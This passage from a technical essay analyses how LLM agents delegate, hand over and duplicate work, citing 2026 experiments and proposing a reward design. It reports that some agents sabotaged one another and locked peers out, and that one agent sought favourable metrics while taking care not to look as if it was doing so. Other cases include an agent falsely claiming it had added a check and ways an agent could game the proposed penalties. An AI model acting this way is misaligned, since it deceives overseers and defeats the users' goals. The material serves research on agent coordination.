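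None of these rewards has a term for giving up a task. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 works and divided what a delegator can learn into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Zhang found no method that trains the decision to stop. Stopping here means ending the whole job, and none of the five decisions covers giving up one task while continuing with others. The systems from Moonshot, Lan and Wu also learned mostly on research tasks, in which agents read web pages and write reports. These agents seldom edit the same files, so they have little opportunity to learn about late writes.

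### A proposed reward for letting go

A reward for clean handovers could subtract a penalty for each way of failing to let go. The version below is a proposal with invented weights, and it is untested:

R = S − 0.5·D − 0.2·L − 0.1·P − 0.5·A

- S is 1 if the finished work passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.
- D is the share of all the agents' steps that duplicate delegated work.
- L is the number of late writes that former owners attempt, including those that a token check rejects.
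- P is the number of orphaned processes.
- A is the number of abandoned tasks, which the worker doesn't finish and the delegator doesn't reclaim.

Suppose the shop's delegator spends 20 of the team's 100 steps on a second migration, makes one late write and leaves the test watcher running, but the worker repairs the damage and the tests pass. The reward is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6, whereas a clean handover would have earned 1. If the reward measured only the result, both handovers would have earned 1, and the delegator would have had no reason to change its behavior.

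However, a delegator that never delegates also earns 1 if it can finish the work alone. This is a serious problem early in training, when clean handovers are rare. The training method that Wu and colleagues use compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose three attempts include a messy handover and earn 0.6, and in the fourth the agent does everything itself and earns 1. The average is 0.7, so training reinforces the fourth attempt and discourages the other three. The agent may stop delegating before it discovers a clean handover.

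Moonshot addressed serial collapse by rewarding the delegator for starting subagents. A more direct remedy here would be to begin each training attempt just after a handover, when the worker already has the migration but the delegator still has the old item in its plan, an outdated copy of the schema file and a running watcher. The delegator can't avoid the penalties by refusing to delegate, because the delegation has already happened. The decision whether to delegate would then need separate training and measures. *MS-Eval* (2026) measures both missed opportunities to delegate (the under-delegation rate) and unnecessary delegation (the over-delegation rate).

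An agent could find ways around the other penalties too:

| Penalty | How an agent could avoid it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate work | Write the migration again and call it a check | Count a check only if it consists of reading and running tests |
| Late writes | Rush half-finished changes into the files just before the handover, or save them under a new name | Test the state of the files at the handover, and count new files that serve the same purpose |
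| Orphaned processes | Kill every process, including ones the user needs, or pass them all to the worker | Penalise the loss of needed processes, and let the worker refuse the others |
| Abandoned tasks | Reclaim the task at the first delay | Penalise reclaiming from a worker that is making progress |

An agent could realistically make rushed changes before handing over a task. In an example from *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a developer agent did part of a testing agent's job before delegating it, and the delegated task failed because the file already existed. A penalty that applies only after the handover would not cover this.

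The remedies also make training more complex. Zhang warns that every extra term in a reward gives the agent something else to exploit, and finds that researchers still set the weights by hand. Training may also need another language model to judge whether an agent has checked a script or rewritten it. If the judge comes from the same family as the agent, the two can drift together during training until the judge's scores are of little use.

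Moonshot could let its extra rewards fade to zero because a delegator that has learned to split up tasks still gets better results by doing so. But an orphaned process rarely affects whether the finished work passes its tests, so a delegator might stop cleaning up if the penalty for leaving one were removed. These penalties would probably have to stay until the end of training.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

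Anthropic published an experiment in August 2026 that tested whether agents yield to each other. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. All three were told to rewrite the same backend (the part of a program that runs on a server), each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The backend was on a fourth machine that they could all change. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

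All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic then sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- In a truce, all three agents agreed on a solution, for example to stop and wait.
- In an ending by force, one agent locked the others out.
- In an ending by passivity, all but one agent gave up.
- Some conflicts never settled.

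With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce, leaving about 2% for force, passivity and unsettled conflicts combined. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

The agents had the same kind of task and the same harness, so the differences must come largely from the models. This supports the view that yielding is a disposition that agents can have to different degrees. It doesn't show that anyone can train it on purpose, because Anthropic doesn't identify what in the models' training produced the difference. More capable models aren't simply better at yielding. Mythos models often locked the others out first, and some of those runs then ended in a truce after the agent had reversed the lockout. In a handover,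 such a reversal would come too late, because a delegator that holds on for an hour before giving way could already have ruined the test database.

The experiment did not test delegation. No agent had handed the backend to another and none had a better claim to it, so the agents could not tell from their instructions alone who should yield. A delegator can tell more easily because it gave the task away itself, but it has to remember doing so. If it forgets and starts a second migration, it may see no sign of the worker until their scripts interfere, whereas three agents in open conflict soon notice each other.

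Many of the truces resembled a clean handover in that the agents removed the harmful programs they had left running, explained the conflict in messages to each other and asked for a human to step in.

### When an agent should hold its ground

The main objection to training agents to let go is that they may learn to give way when they shouldn't. In several of Anthropic's episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest for the backend, which the version with the best performance would win. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent using Rust won, and the others accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions, though no user had agreed to a contest. The Rust agent had also looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Under Cohen and Levesque's theory, the losers could have decided that their goals were now impossible, but a joint goal with their users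 would have required them to tell the users so.

Agents can also be too quick to accept what a group thinks. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts supporting the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Agents in the groups either didn't share their own information or didn't insist on it.

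A delegator often has information of this kind. Suppose it knows from the user's original request that some old orders never shipped. If the worker and a reviewer agree on a script that gives those orders delivery dates, the delegator should object and, if necessary, reclaim the task. A delegator that has learned to stay out of delegated work might say nothing. Training should therefore penalise the delegator for changing the files, but not for messaging the worker or reclaiming the task with good reason.

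Deference can also leave a task without an owner. If the delegator and the worker are both unsure who is responsible for the migration and both tend to yield, nobody will write it. This is a particular risk with copies of the same model, which tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch the same name.

An agent that yields to anyone who claims a task is also easy to exploit. Anthropic tested models that had to choose routes based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent that believes a false report about a route might also believe a false claim of ownership.

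An agent can avoid both problems by letting go of a task only when a reliable record, such as a lock service or a workflow engine, lists another owner. Training can teach the agent to check that record and act on it, but can't replace the record.

### Habits that nobody can read

Engineers can read the code that compares two fencing tokens and work out what it will do. Because they can't predict an agent's learned behavior by reading the model's weights in the same way, they have to test the agent in many situations and hope that these resemble the ones it will meet.

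Small changes in training can alter such a habit. In the longest training run by Wu and colleagues, the number of critical steps began to rise faster after about 50 rounds, without a lasting improvement in accuracy. A habit may also fail to carry over to a different setting. Zhang notes that Moonshot reported training K2.5 with up to 100 subagents, while its successor K2.6 runs with up to 300. Zhang adds that researchers have hardly studied how well a delegator's behaviour transfers between team sizes.

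Inspection is somewhat easier when agents write out their reasoning. Anthropic learned of the Rust agent's motives because the agent had written in its reasoning that it should be careful not to look as if it was shopping for a favourable measure. Forgetting is harder to detect this way, because a delegator that has forgotten its test watcher won't mention it, but the harness's list of running processes would still include the watcher.

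## Do agents stop working on what they have delegated?

Leases, workflow engines and separate copies all account for the possibility that a delegator will keep working on a task it has given away, while training is meant to prevent this. The choice between them depends partly on how well agents already follow a handover rule. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that agents often break such rules when they appear only in a prompt. But most of these experiments studied situations similar to a handover, such as two agents dividing up a job, so they are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often delegators break a handover rule.

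A delegator that writes a second migration may have failed in one of three ways, each with its own remedy:

| Failure of | In the migration case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nothing in the delegator's context shows that a worker has the migration | Make sure the delegator reads the current record of owners before it acts |
| Will | The delegator's context shows this, and it writes the script anyway | Train the agent, or block its writes |
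| Tooling | The delegator tries to comply, but the harness restarts it with its old plan | Fix the harness |

"Will" describes only the agent's behaviour here. When an agent acts against information in its context, an observer usually can't tell whether it ignored the information or overlooked it among thousands of other lines.

### Cursor's lock file

Cursor's first attempt to run many agents on one project relied on a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

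Lin reports that this failed quickly. Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or tried to take or release it when they weren't allowed to. According to Lin's first account of the experiment, some agents tried to take a lock they already held, some failed while holding one, and some changed the file without taking the lock at all. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting. More prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished its work, but they rarely used it.

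By then Cursor had moved from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and later to GPT-5.2, because the GPT models followed instructions more precisely. Lin says the trouble arose because the agents didn't understand the significance of holding a lock.

Some of these failures had little to do with understanding. An agent that crashes can't release its lock, but a lease would have expired on its own. An agent that changes the file without holding the lock breaks its instructions, but a file service that refused such changes would have stopped it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against locks that agents operate themselves, but much weaker evidence against leases that a harness acquires, renews and releases for them.

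Lin nevertheless thinks prompts influenced the whole system more than the harness or the models did, and found constraints more effective than reminders. For example, "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than telling agents to remember to finish. By analogy, "do not edit the schema file until the worker reports" should work better than "remember that the worker has the migration". Cursor's trouble with the lock suggests that better wording won't always be enough.

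### Delegators that do the work themselves

Cursor next gave its agents different roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and could start workers, and a judge decided whether the job needed another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up everyone else, and the plan couldn't easily change between rounds. Cursor therefore let the executor plan as well, and later removed the judge.

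The enlarged role went badly. In Lin's view, this executor had too many roles (Lin lists nine) and sometimes did the work itself. It also slept at random, stopped running agents and declared the project finished too early.

Overload is a plausible explanation, since the executor had caused less trouble when it had fewer jobs. However, planners in Cursor's final design write no code, so the design's success doesn't show whether a planner that had fewer jobs but could still edit code would leave its workers' tasks alone. The delegator in the online shop is more like the overloaded executor, because it builds the web page while it supervises the migration.

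The same habit appears in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, a benchmark from May 2026 that simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent has only the tools for its own role and must delegate everything else. The best of 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks.

In one example, a developer agent did part of the testing agent's job, creating a checklist file, before delegating the job. The benchmark's strict access controls couldn't prevent this because the developer and the tester use the same code-hosting service. The paper does not count such cases or name the models involved.

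Access controls did stop a similar attempt by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In one workflow, an agent running this model had to send an email, create a calendar event and pass the update of a help article to a specialist. It completed the first two steps and then tried to update the article itself, but it didn't have the tools. The instructions had named the specialist, so this was a failure of will as defined above. Blocking the agent prevented an unauthorised change, but the article still wasn't updated because the specialist never received proper instructions. An error message that names the right agent would give the delegator a better chance to correct itself.

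The paper lists such attempts among three recurring faults of this model. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 52.5% of the individual stages in the benchmark's 40 multi-stage workflows, compared with 56.7% for the larger model, but it completed nine whole workflows and the larger model completed six. The difference of three workflows could easily be chance, but it fits the paper's conclusion that a model can get better at its own work without getting better at passing work on.

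### Broken promises between partners

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same project. The features were compatible but affected overlapping parts of the code. The agents could message each other at any time. At the end, a program merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

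Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell as the group grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Khatua and colleagues then read the records of 50 failures and identified a cause for each:

| Cause | What went wrong | Share of failures |
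|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent clearly described its work, but the other acted as if that work weren't happening | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | The agents didn't exchange the information they needed, for example because one left a question unanswered | 26% |

In one broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 of a file and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. In one failure of expectation, an agent announced where it would insert some global filters, and its partner received the message but wrote its own part as if the filters wouldn't exist.

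A delegator makes the second error if it receives the worker's confirmation and writes the migration anyway. Expectation and commitment failures made up 74% of the total, and more messages would probably have prevented few of them, because the agent already had the information or had made the promise itself. The main experiment supports this. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Better prompts brought only marginal gains.

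Early, specific agreements did help agents avoid conflicts. When the first message contained a plan, the agents' edits conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% when it didn't. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more file paths and line numbers. In the best examples of divided work, both agents confirmed who would do what. A delegator could list the files it is giving up and wait for the worker to confirm.

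These results probably make ordinary delegation look harder than it is, because neither agent in a pair had authority over the other. Anthropic observed in August 2026 that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with defined requests and responses, but struggle to work with long-lived peers. A delegator that starts a subagent and waits for its report is in the easier position. Agents that pick tasks from a shared list are closer to Khatua and colleagues' pairs.

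### A claim that went unread

An agent can respect other agents' claims only if it knows about them. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) traces a case in which two agents each built the same features. They were among four GPT-5.5 agents rewriting libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language. The agents used CORAL, a research system in which each agent chooses its own next step and shares notes and results with the others.

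| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Agent A submits a check for duplicate attribute names, which raises the best score from 8.42 to 8.74 |
| 2 | Agent B submits a nearly identical check and also scores 8.74. It had read the log of attempts only before A's submission |
| Before 10 | Both agents notice the duplication. B posts a note claiming the next feature so that the others will avoid it, but A doesn't check the notes again |
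| 10 | A submits the feature that B claimed and raises the score to 9.79 |
| 13 | B submits its own version and also scores 9.79 |

The second duplication happened because A didn't know that B had claimed the feature. B had announced its claim in a note, as a handover rule would require, but A didn't read it. A lock service would have worked better, because A would have had to request the feature before starting and would have learned that B had it. CORAL also hid the waste by marking both of B's submissions as improvements, because it compared each with the version B had started from.

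Zhang, Ji and colleagues built a system in which an advisor agent assigns a different experiment to each worker. To test how much the assignments mattered, they had the advisor propose experiments but hid the proposals from the workers. In one round, the advisor proposed three different features, but all three workers added the same one, a function for decoding special characters, and none of them improved the score. Both repetitions had a round with similar overlap. Later, two workers submitted files identical except for the name of one label. Since copies of a model tend to make the same choices, a delegator and its workers could easily pick the same task without an explicit assignment.

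Their system also starts every agent with a fresh context, which the harness assembles from its own records. A delegator in such a system couldn't return to the migration out of habit, because the harness would leave it off the delegator's task list. But a delegator that resumed its old conversation would find the migration still in its plan. Resuming had a similar effect in another CORAL run, where agents had decided that their solutions were optimal. Restarting them didn't help, because each resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

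The harness can't always correct that plan by editing the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model released in November 2026, warns that the service can reject a request if an earlier message has changed and the request includes the model's previous reasoning. In that case, the harness has to either add a message stating that the worker owns the migration or start a new conversation. If it adds a message, the old plan stays in the delegator's context and contradicts the new message.

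### Findings that never reach the delegator

A delegator can also stop working on a task so completely that the worker can't get the information it needs. In one case from *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, an agent delegated an update to a help article without including the text. The worker asked for it, but the delegator had already ended its part of the job and didn't reply.

In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (November 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how much information is lost when agents report back to the agent that delegated to them. They planted 73 numerical conflicts in collections of business documents, for example by changing a company's revenue in some files but not in others. Agents that hadn't been told about the conflicts then had to write a report on problems in the documents. Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, worked under three policies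 with the same spending limit: a single agent did everything, a lead agent could choose whether to delegate, or a lead agent had to delegate all the reading and couldn't open the documents itself.

| Share of planted conflicts | Single agent | Delegation optional | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents together read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
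| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Agents that were required to delegate found the most evidence but used the least of it. In cases where the workers had between them read both of the conflicting revenue figures, both figures reached the lead agent only about a third of the time. A worker that reads only one figure has no reason to suspect it and may leave it out of a short report. When one worker had read both figures, the agents required to delegate flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When the figures were split between workers, they flagged only 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent.

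The same could happen in the online shop. The migration worker may notice that some old orders have no shipping address, which is harmless for its script but breaks the delivery estimate on the web page. Only the delegator knows about both the migration and the web page, and it will miss the problem if the worker reports only that the migration passed its tests. The worker should report unexpected facts about the data even if they didn't affect its task.

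### Checking a result without redoing it

In these results, a lead that can read the sources itself seems to do better, but it may repeat its workers' reading. The two GPT models started workers in fewer than half of their runs when delegation was optional, and those workers reported both figures for only 0.7% of the conflicts. Their leads did nearly all the useful reading themselves, so the better results under this policy can't come from checking the workers' reports.

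Haiku started workers in every run. Its workers supplied both figures for 37.0% of the conflicts, and including what the lead read itself raised this only to 37.7%. Yet Haiku flagged 30.1% of the conflicts in its reports, compared with 17.8% when delegation was required. One reason may be that the lead could give several workers the same documents, so a single worker more often reported both figures. If so, some duplicate reading was worthwhile, because it let one worker compare facts that a strict division of documents would have split between workers.

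An agent may also redo work because it can't check it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training makes models cautious about claims they can't verify. This caution is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them, but an agent in a separate copy of the code can't see whether its partner really added a function, so it tends to continue as if the function didn't exist. They call this the trust paradox, a hypothesis their experiment didn't test. They propose that agents include something checkable in their messages, such as the exact first line of the new function. In a handover, read access to the worker's branch would serve the same purpose.

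Checking uses extra tokens. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro often checked the system's state repeatedly and consulted other agents before completing an action. It was the most accurate model, but its successful runs often used many more tokens.

For code and data, a check can be far cheaper than doing the work again. Suppose the migration has filled in delivery dates for 40,000 orders and the delegator examines n of them at random. If a share p of the dates is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is

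1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the dates are wrong, a sample of 60 orders has about a 95% chance of including a wrong date. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 6%, so the delegator also needs to test unusual orders, such as those that never shipped. The delegator can do both checks without a second migration script.

In research tasks, checking delegated work is harder to separate from redoing it, because checking means rereading the source, which was most of the original work. The trained delegator in Lan and colleagues' SearchSwarm opened pages that its subagents had cited, so it at least didn't have to repeat the search for them.

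As a practical rule, the delegator should end a check by either accepting the result or returning it with reasons. If it finds a wrong date in a script and wants to make the correction itself, it should first reclaim the task, because it would be acting as owner again. This applies even to a one-line correction, since the worker may be editing the same line.

### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A lead agent was instructed to divide the problem and assign the parts to the other 999. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a common database.

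When Anthropic first tried to produce such a proof, its agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic fixed this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements still need a proof. Dozens of agents then completed the first version in 11 days, with a researcher directing them. The larger team had neither the platform nor a researcher directing it, and used a third as many output tokens.

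The model had improved in the meantime, from one roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 to an early version of Fable 5.2. The agents also received 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved, and their database handled simultaneous writes, so they didn't have to manage a lock as Cursor's agents had. Proofs are also unusually easy to check without redoing them, since a program verifies every step. The run shows that a very large team can finish a demanding project with shared records of this kind, but the time and token figures don't show how often two agents proved the same thing.

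Cursor's later work separates the effect of the harness from that of the model more clearly. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares Cursor's old and new systems using the same models and time limit. Both had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation. The new system did better with every choice of models. With Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of a hidden set of tests after four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one within two hours because it was getting out of control.

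Both systems used the same models, so the improvement must have come from the harness. But Cursor changed many things at once, including the version control system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one ownership rule. Lin thinks it helps that planners never implement anything, because their context doesn't fill up with details. Planners in the new system still duplicated work, though. Two planners that had no information about each other could have the same concept built in different ways.

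There is less evidence about how the newest models behave. In Anthropic's experiment with incompatible instructions, newer Claude models agreed to a truce more often than older ones, but none of them had delegated anything. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* calls that model "significantly more dependable" at starting and sustaining parallel subagents. However, Anthropic is describing its own product, and a model can be good at keeping subagents busy while still interfering with their work.

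According to the guide to Fable 5.2, the model still sometimes starts more subagents than a task needs, which creates more handovers that can go wrong. It also sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, particularly at lower effort settings. For example, it may stop after listing what remains or after an ordinary timeout. Anthropic suggests instructing it to avoid stopping "while you still owe work the user asked for".

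That instruction is risky for a delegator. It is still responsible for giving the user working delivery dates while the worker handles the migration, so it could take the instruction as a reason to write the script itself. A safer prompt would also specify what the delegator may do in the meantime: finish the web page, prepare its checks, and then wait for the worker's report.

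## Does preventing overlap cost less than tolerating it?

Keeping two agents off the same task slows them down, because they have to look up who owns what, wait for replies and sometimes sit idle. If their work rarely overlaps, it may be more efficient to let them do some of it twice and discard the extra copy, as Cursor did in its browser project. The evidence favours preventing duplicate work on whole tasks, and tolerating it on small pieces that a program can check or merge.

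### When a claim pays for itself

The duplicate-work rate is the share of completed tasks that another agent had already completed. Useful throughput, or goodput, is the number of different tasks agents complete in a given time. If ten agents complete 50 tasks in an hour and 10 of these are repeats, the duplicate-work rate is 20% and the useful throughput is 40 tasks an hour.

Let w be the cost of doing a task, c the cost of claiming it first, and D the duplicate-work rate without claims. Without claims, the agents complete 1/(1 − D) tasks on average for each useful result, at a cost of w/(1 − D). If claims prevent every duplicate, each result costs w + c. Claiming is then cheaper when

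D > c / (w + c)

Suppose the migration in the online shop takes 20 minutes and claiming it takes 30 seconds. Claiming saves time overall if more than 2.4% of completed tasks would otherwise be repeats. For a one-minute task, the same claim saves time only if the rate is above 33%.

The cost c includes any time agents spend waiting. Cursor's lock file cut the output of 20 agents to that of one to three, so it would have been worthwhile only if at least 85% of their work had otherwise been duplicated. Requests for work can also add a lot to c. In an Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they started programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,000 requests per job. A harness can avoid this by notifying agents when a task becomes free.

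A claim takes unusually little work in a delegation because the delegator has already chosen a worker. The harness only has to record the choice and take the task off the delegator's list.

### Why leases alone don't stop duplicate work

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measured both quantities in a simulation of grite, a tool that stores agents' task records inside a Git repository instead of on a central server. The simulated agents picked tasks from a fixed pool. Under one arrangement they picked freely. Under another, an agent had to take a lease on a task before starting it. Under the last, agents took leases and also consulted a shared record, so that they could skip tasks that others had finished. With 32 agents, the results were:

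| Arrangement | Duplicate-work rate | Useful throughput (tasks per round) | Conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 | 410 |
| Leases | 64% | 3.84 | 138 |
| Leases and a shared record | 0% | 8.00 | 48 |

Dividing the useful throughput by the share of work that wasn't duplicated gives the total number of tasks completed, which was about 11 per round under the first two arrangements and 8 under the last. With the shared record, the agents completed about a quarter fewer tasks, but all of them were new.

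Leases alone left most of the duplication because a lease ends when the work does. Suppose the worker finishes the migration after 20 minutes and releases its lease. Ten minutes later the delegator finishes the web page, finds the migration in its old plan, acquires the free lease and writes a second migration. The lock service worked correctly, since the two agents never worked on the task at the same time. To prevent this duplication, the delegator has to check whether the task is already finished. It should check after it acquires the lease, because the worker might finish after an earlier check and then release the lease.

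In a separate run with more competition for tasks, agents with leases alone repeated finished tasks 180 times, compared with 36 times for agents with no coordination. Agents with the shared record never repeated a finished task. These are total counts, so the agents with leases alone may have repeated more tasks because they completed more overall. Sarkar also counted 128 cases in which an agent was stuck because the system kept refusing its requests for leases, compared with 12 with the shared record, probably because agents stopped asking for tasks that were already done.

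Sarkar developed grite. The simulated agents were scripts, not language models, and always followed the rules, whereas Cursor's agents failed to release locks or ignored them. Grite's leases are advisory, so they would not stop an agent that ignored them. The tasks were also abstract units with no code, so the simulation could not include partial overlap, such as two agents writing half of the same function.

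The size of the effect depends heavily on how many tasks there are for each agent. Sarkar raised the number of agents from 2 to 32 while keeping the number of tasks fixed, and without coordination, the rate of duplicate work rose with each increase. A project with thousands of open tasks would have far fewer collisions. Sarkar concludes that agents need both leases and shared state, but did not test a shared record without leases, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the leases contributed.

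Still, the reason leases fail would also apply to language models. Teams may not notice the wasted work, because an agent that abandons a duplicate never submits it, and the project's history contains only the version that was submitted first.

### Sixteen agents and one Linux bug

Agents can duplicate work even when they record their claims, as in Anthropic's C compiler project, which UT Austin's course uses as an example. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in two weeks, each working in its own clone of the repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed its own and removed the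 claim file.

Each of these claims was one small file, so it added very little to the project's cost, which was just under $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions, or about $10 a session. The claims covered tasks, not files, so merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Carlini therefore prevented duplicate tasks and tolerated conflicting edits.

This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

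The Linux kernel was a single large task, so all the agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. If all 16 agents spent one average session on that bug, the fix cost about $160 instead of $10, and 94% of the work was duplicated. Claim files probably didn't help because an agent that knows only that the kernel doesn't build has nothing narrower to claim until it identifies the bug, and by then it has already done much of the work.

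The established compiler that Carlini used to split up the problem was GCC, which was known to build the kernel correctly. The new test program worked as follows:

1. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly, and the bug was elsewhere.
3. If the kernel failed, the test program gave some of the remaining files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the files that caused the failure.

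The agents could then fix different bugs in parallel, without a better lock. Some files failed only when combined with another file, so Carlini also needed a way to find those pairs.

Few projects have a reference as reliable as GCC, but a simpler version of the idea works for any test suite that stops at the first failure. The harness can let the suite run to the end and divide the separate failures among the agents.

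Carlini's agents also often wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the compiler. Carlini gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates, instead of making every agent search for an existing function before writing a new one.

### The shared graph behind the Fermat proof

Anthropic's first attempts at a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed partly because the agents "lost state and duplicated work" (DAPLab, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the Prove2Me platform, published how much of the work was duplicated. Anthropic found that the early work still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate.

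Duplication can spread in such a project. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents without a shared target may write the same lemma (an intermediate theorem) in incompatible ways. A proof that relies on one version can't use the other. Other agents then build on both versions, and the project ends up with two sets of results where it needed one.

Prove2Me prevents much of this by separating each theorem's statement from its proof. An agent can prove a large theorem by assuming several smaller ones, and the platform adds these to a shared graph as open tasks. Another agent can then prove a smaller theorem without loading the larger one. Nobody can edit a published statement, so the proofs that rely on it stay valid. Before adding a statement, agents are supposed to search plain-language descriptions of the existing ones and reuse any match.

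The graph didn't prevent duplication in the proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* includes an assessment that Claude wrote about two weeks after the run. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines in these files were copies, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

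Tolerating this overlap was probably reasonable. The final proof has 29,511 theorems in the shared graph and about 533,000 helper lemmas inside individual files, or 18 for each theorem. Adding the helpers to the graph would have made it 19 times as large, and agents would have had to search it before writing even a trivial lemma. If writing a lemma takes a minute and searching for it takes 30 seconds, searching saves time only when more than a third of the lemmas would otherwise be repeats. The share of repeats here may have been slightly higher than that, but agents would also have had to wait whenever another agent was still working on a lemma they needed.

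Separate files also let the agents work without waiting for each other. Lean, the language the proof is written in, recompiles everything that depends on a changed file. Chen and colleagues note that projects with closely linked files therefore have to process changes in a single queue, which has become the bottleneck for large groups of agents.

Some of the work that duplication creates comes later. An upgrade of Lean and its main library required individual repairs to 5,672 proof files. Claude's assessment doesn't include a count of the repairs that involved copied lemmas, but when a copied lemma breaks, it has to be fixed in every file that contains it. This matters less for a finished proof than for an online shop whose code will change for years.

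Martin reports that in Anthropic's later run with 1,000 agents, the proof was one-seventh as long. Less copying may be part of the reason, but the agents also ran on a newer model.

Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me wrote 151,000 lines formalising a textbook in 13 days, for about $400 in subscriptions. They compare this with an earlier project without the platform, which used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for another textbook in a week. Most of that difference can't be credited to the shared graph. The six agents used newer models, and the prices aren't comparable because the earlier project paid per token while the later one paid a flat monthly rate. Chen and colleagues leave a comparison using the same model to future work.

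### When parallel agents write more code

Claims can work as intended without making a team faster. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested a system of the same name with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent writes the outline of a small web application with placeholders for the missing parts, and up to five others fill them in. They work in a shared document that is a CRDT, so their edits merge automatically.

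To claim a placeholder, an agent writes its name in a shared list, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work. If another agent's name has replaced it, it picks a different placeholder. Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times with the work done in sequence:

| Task | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in amount of code |
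|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

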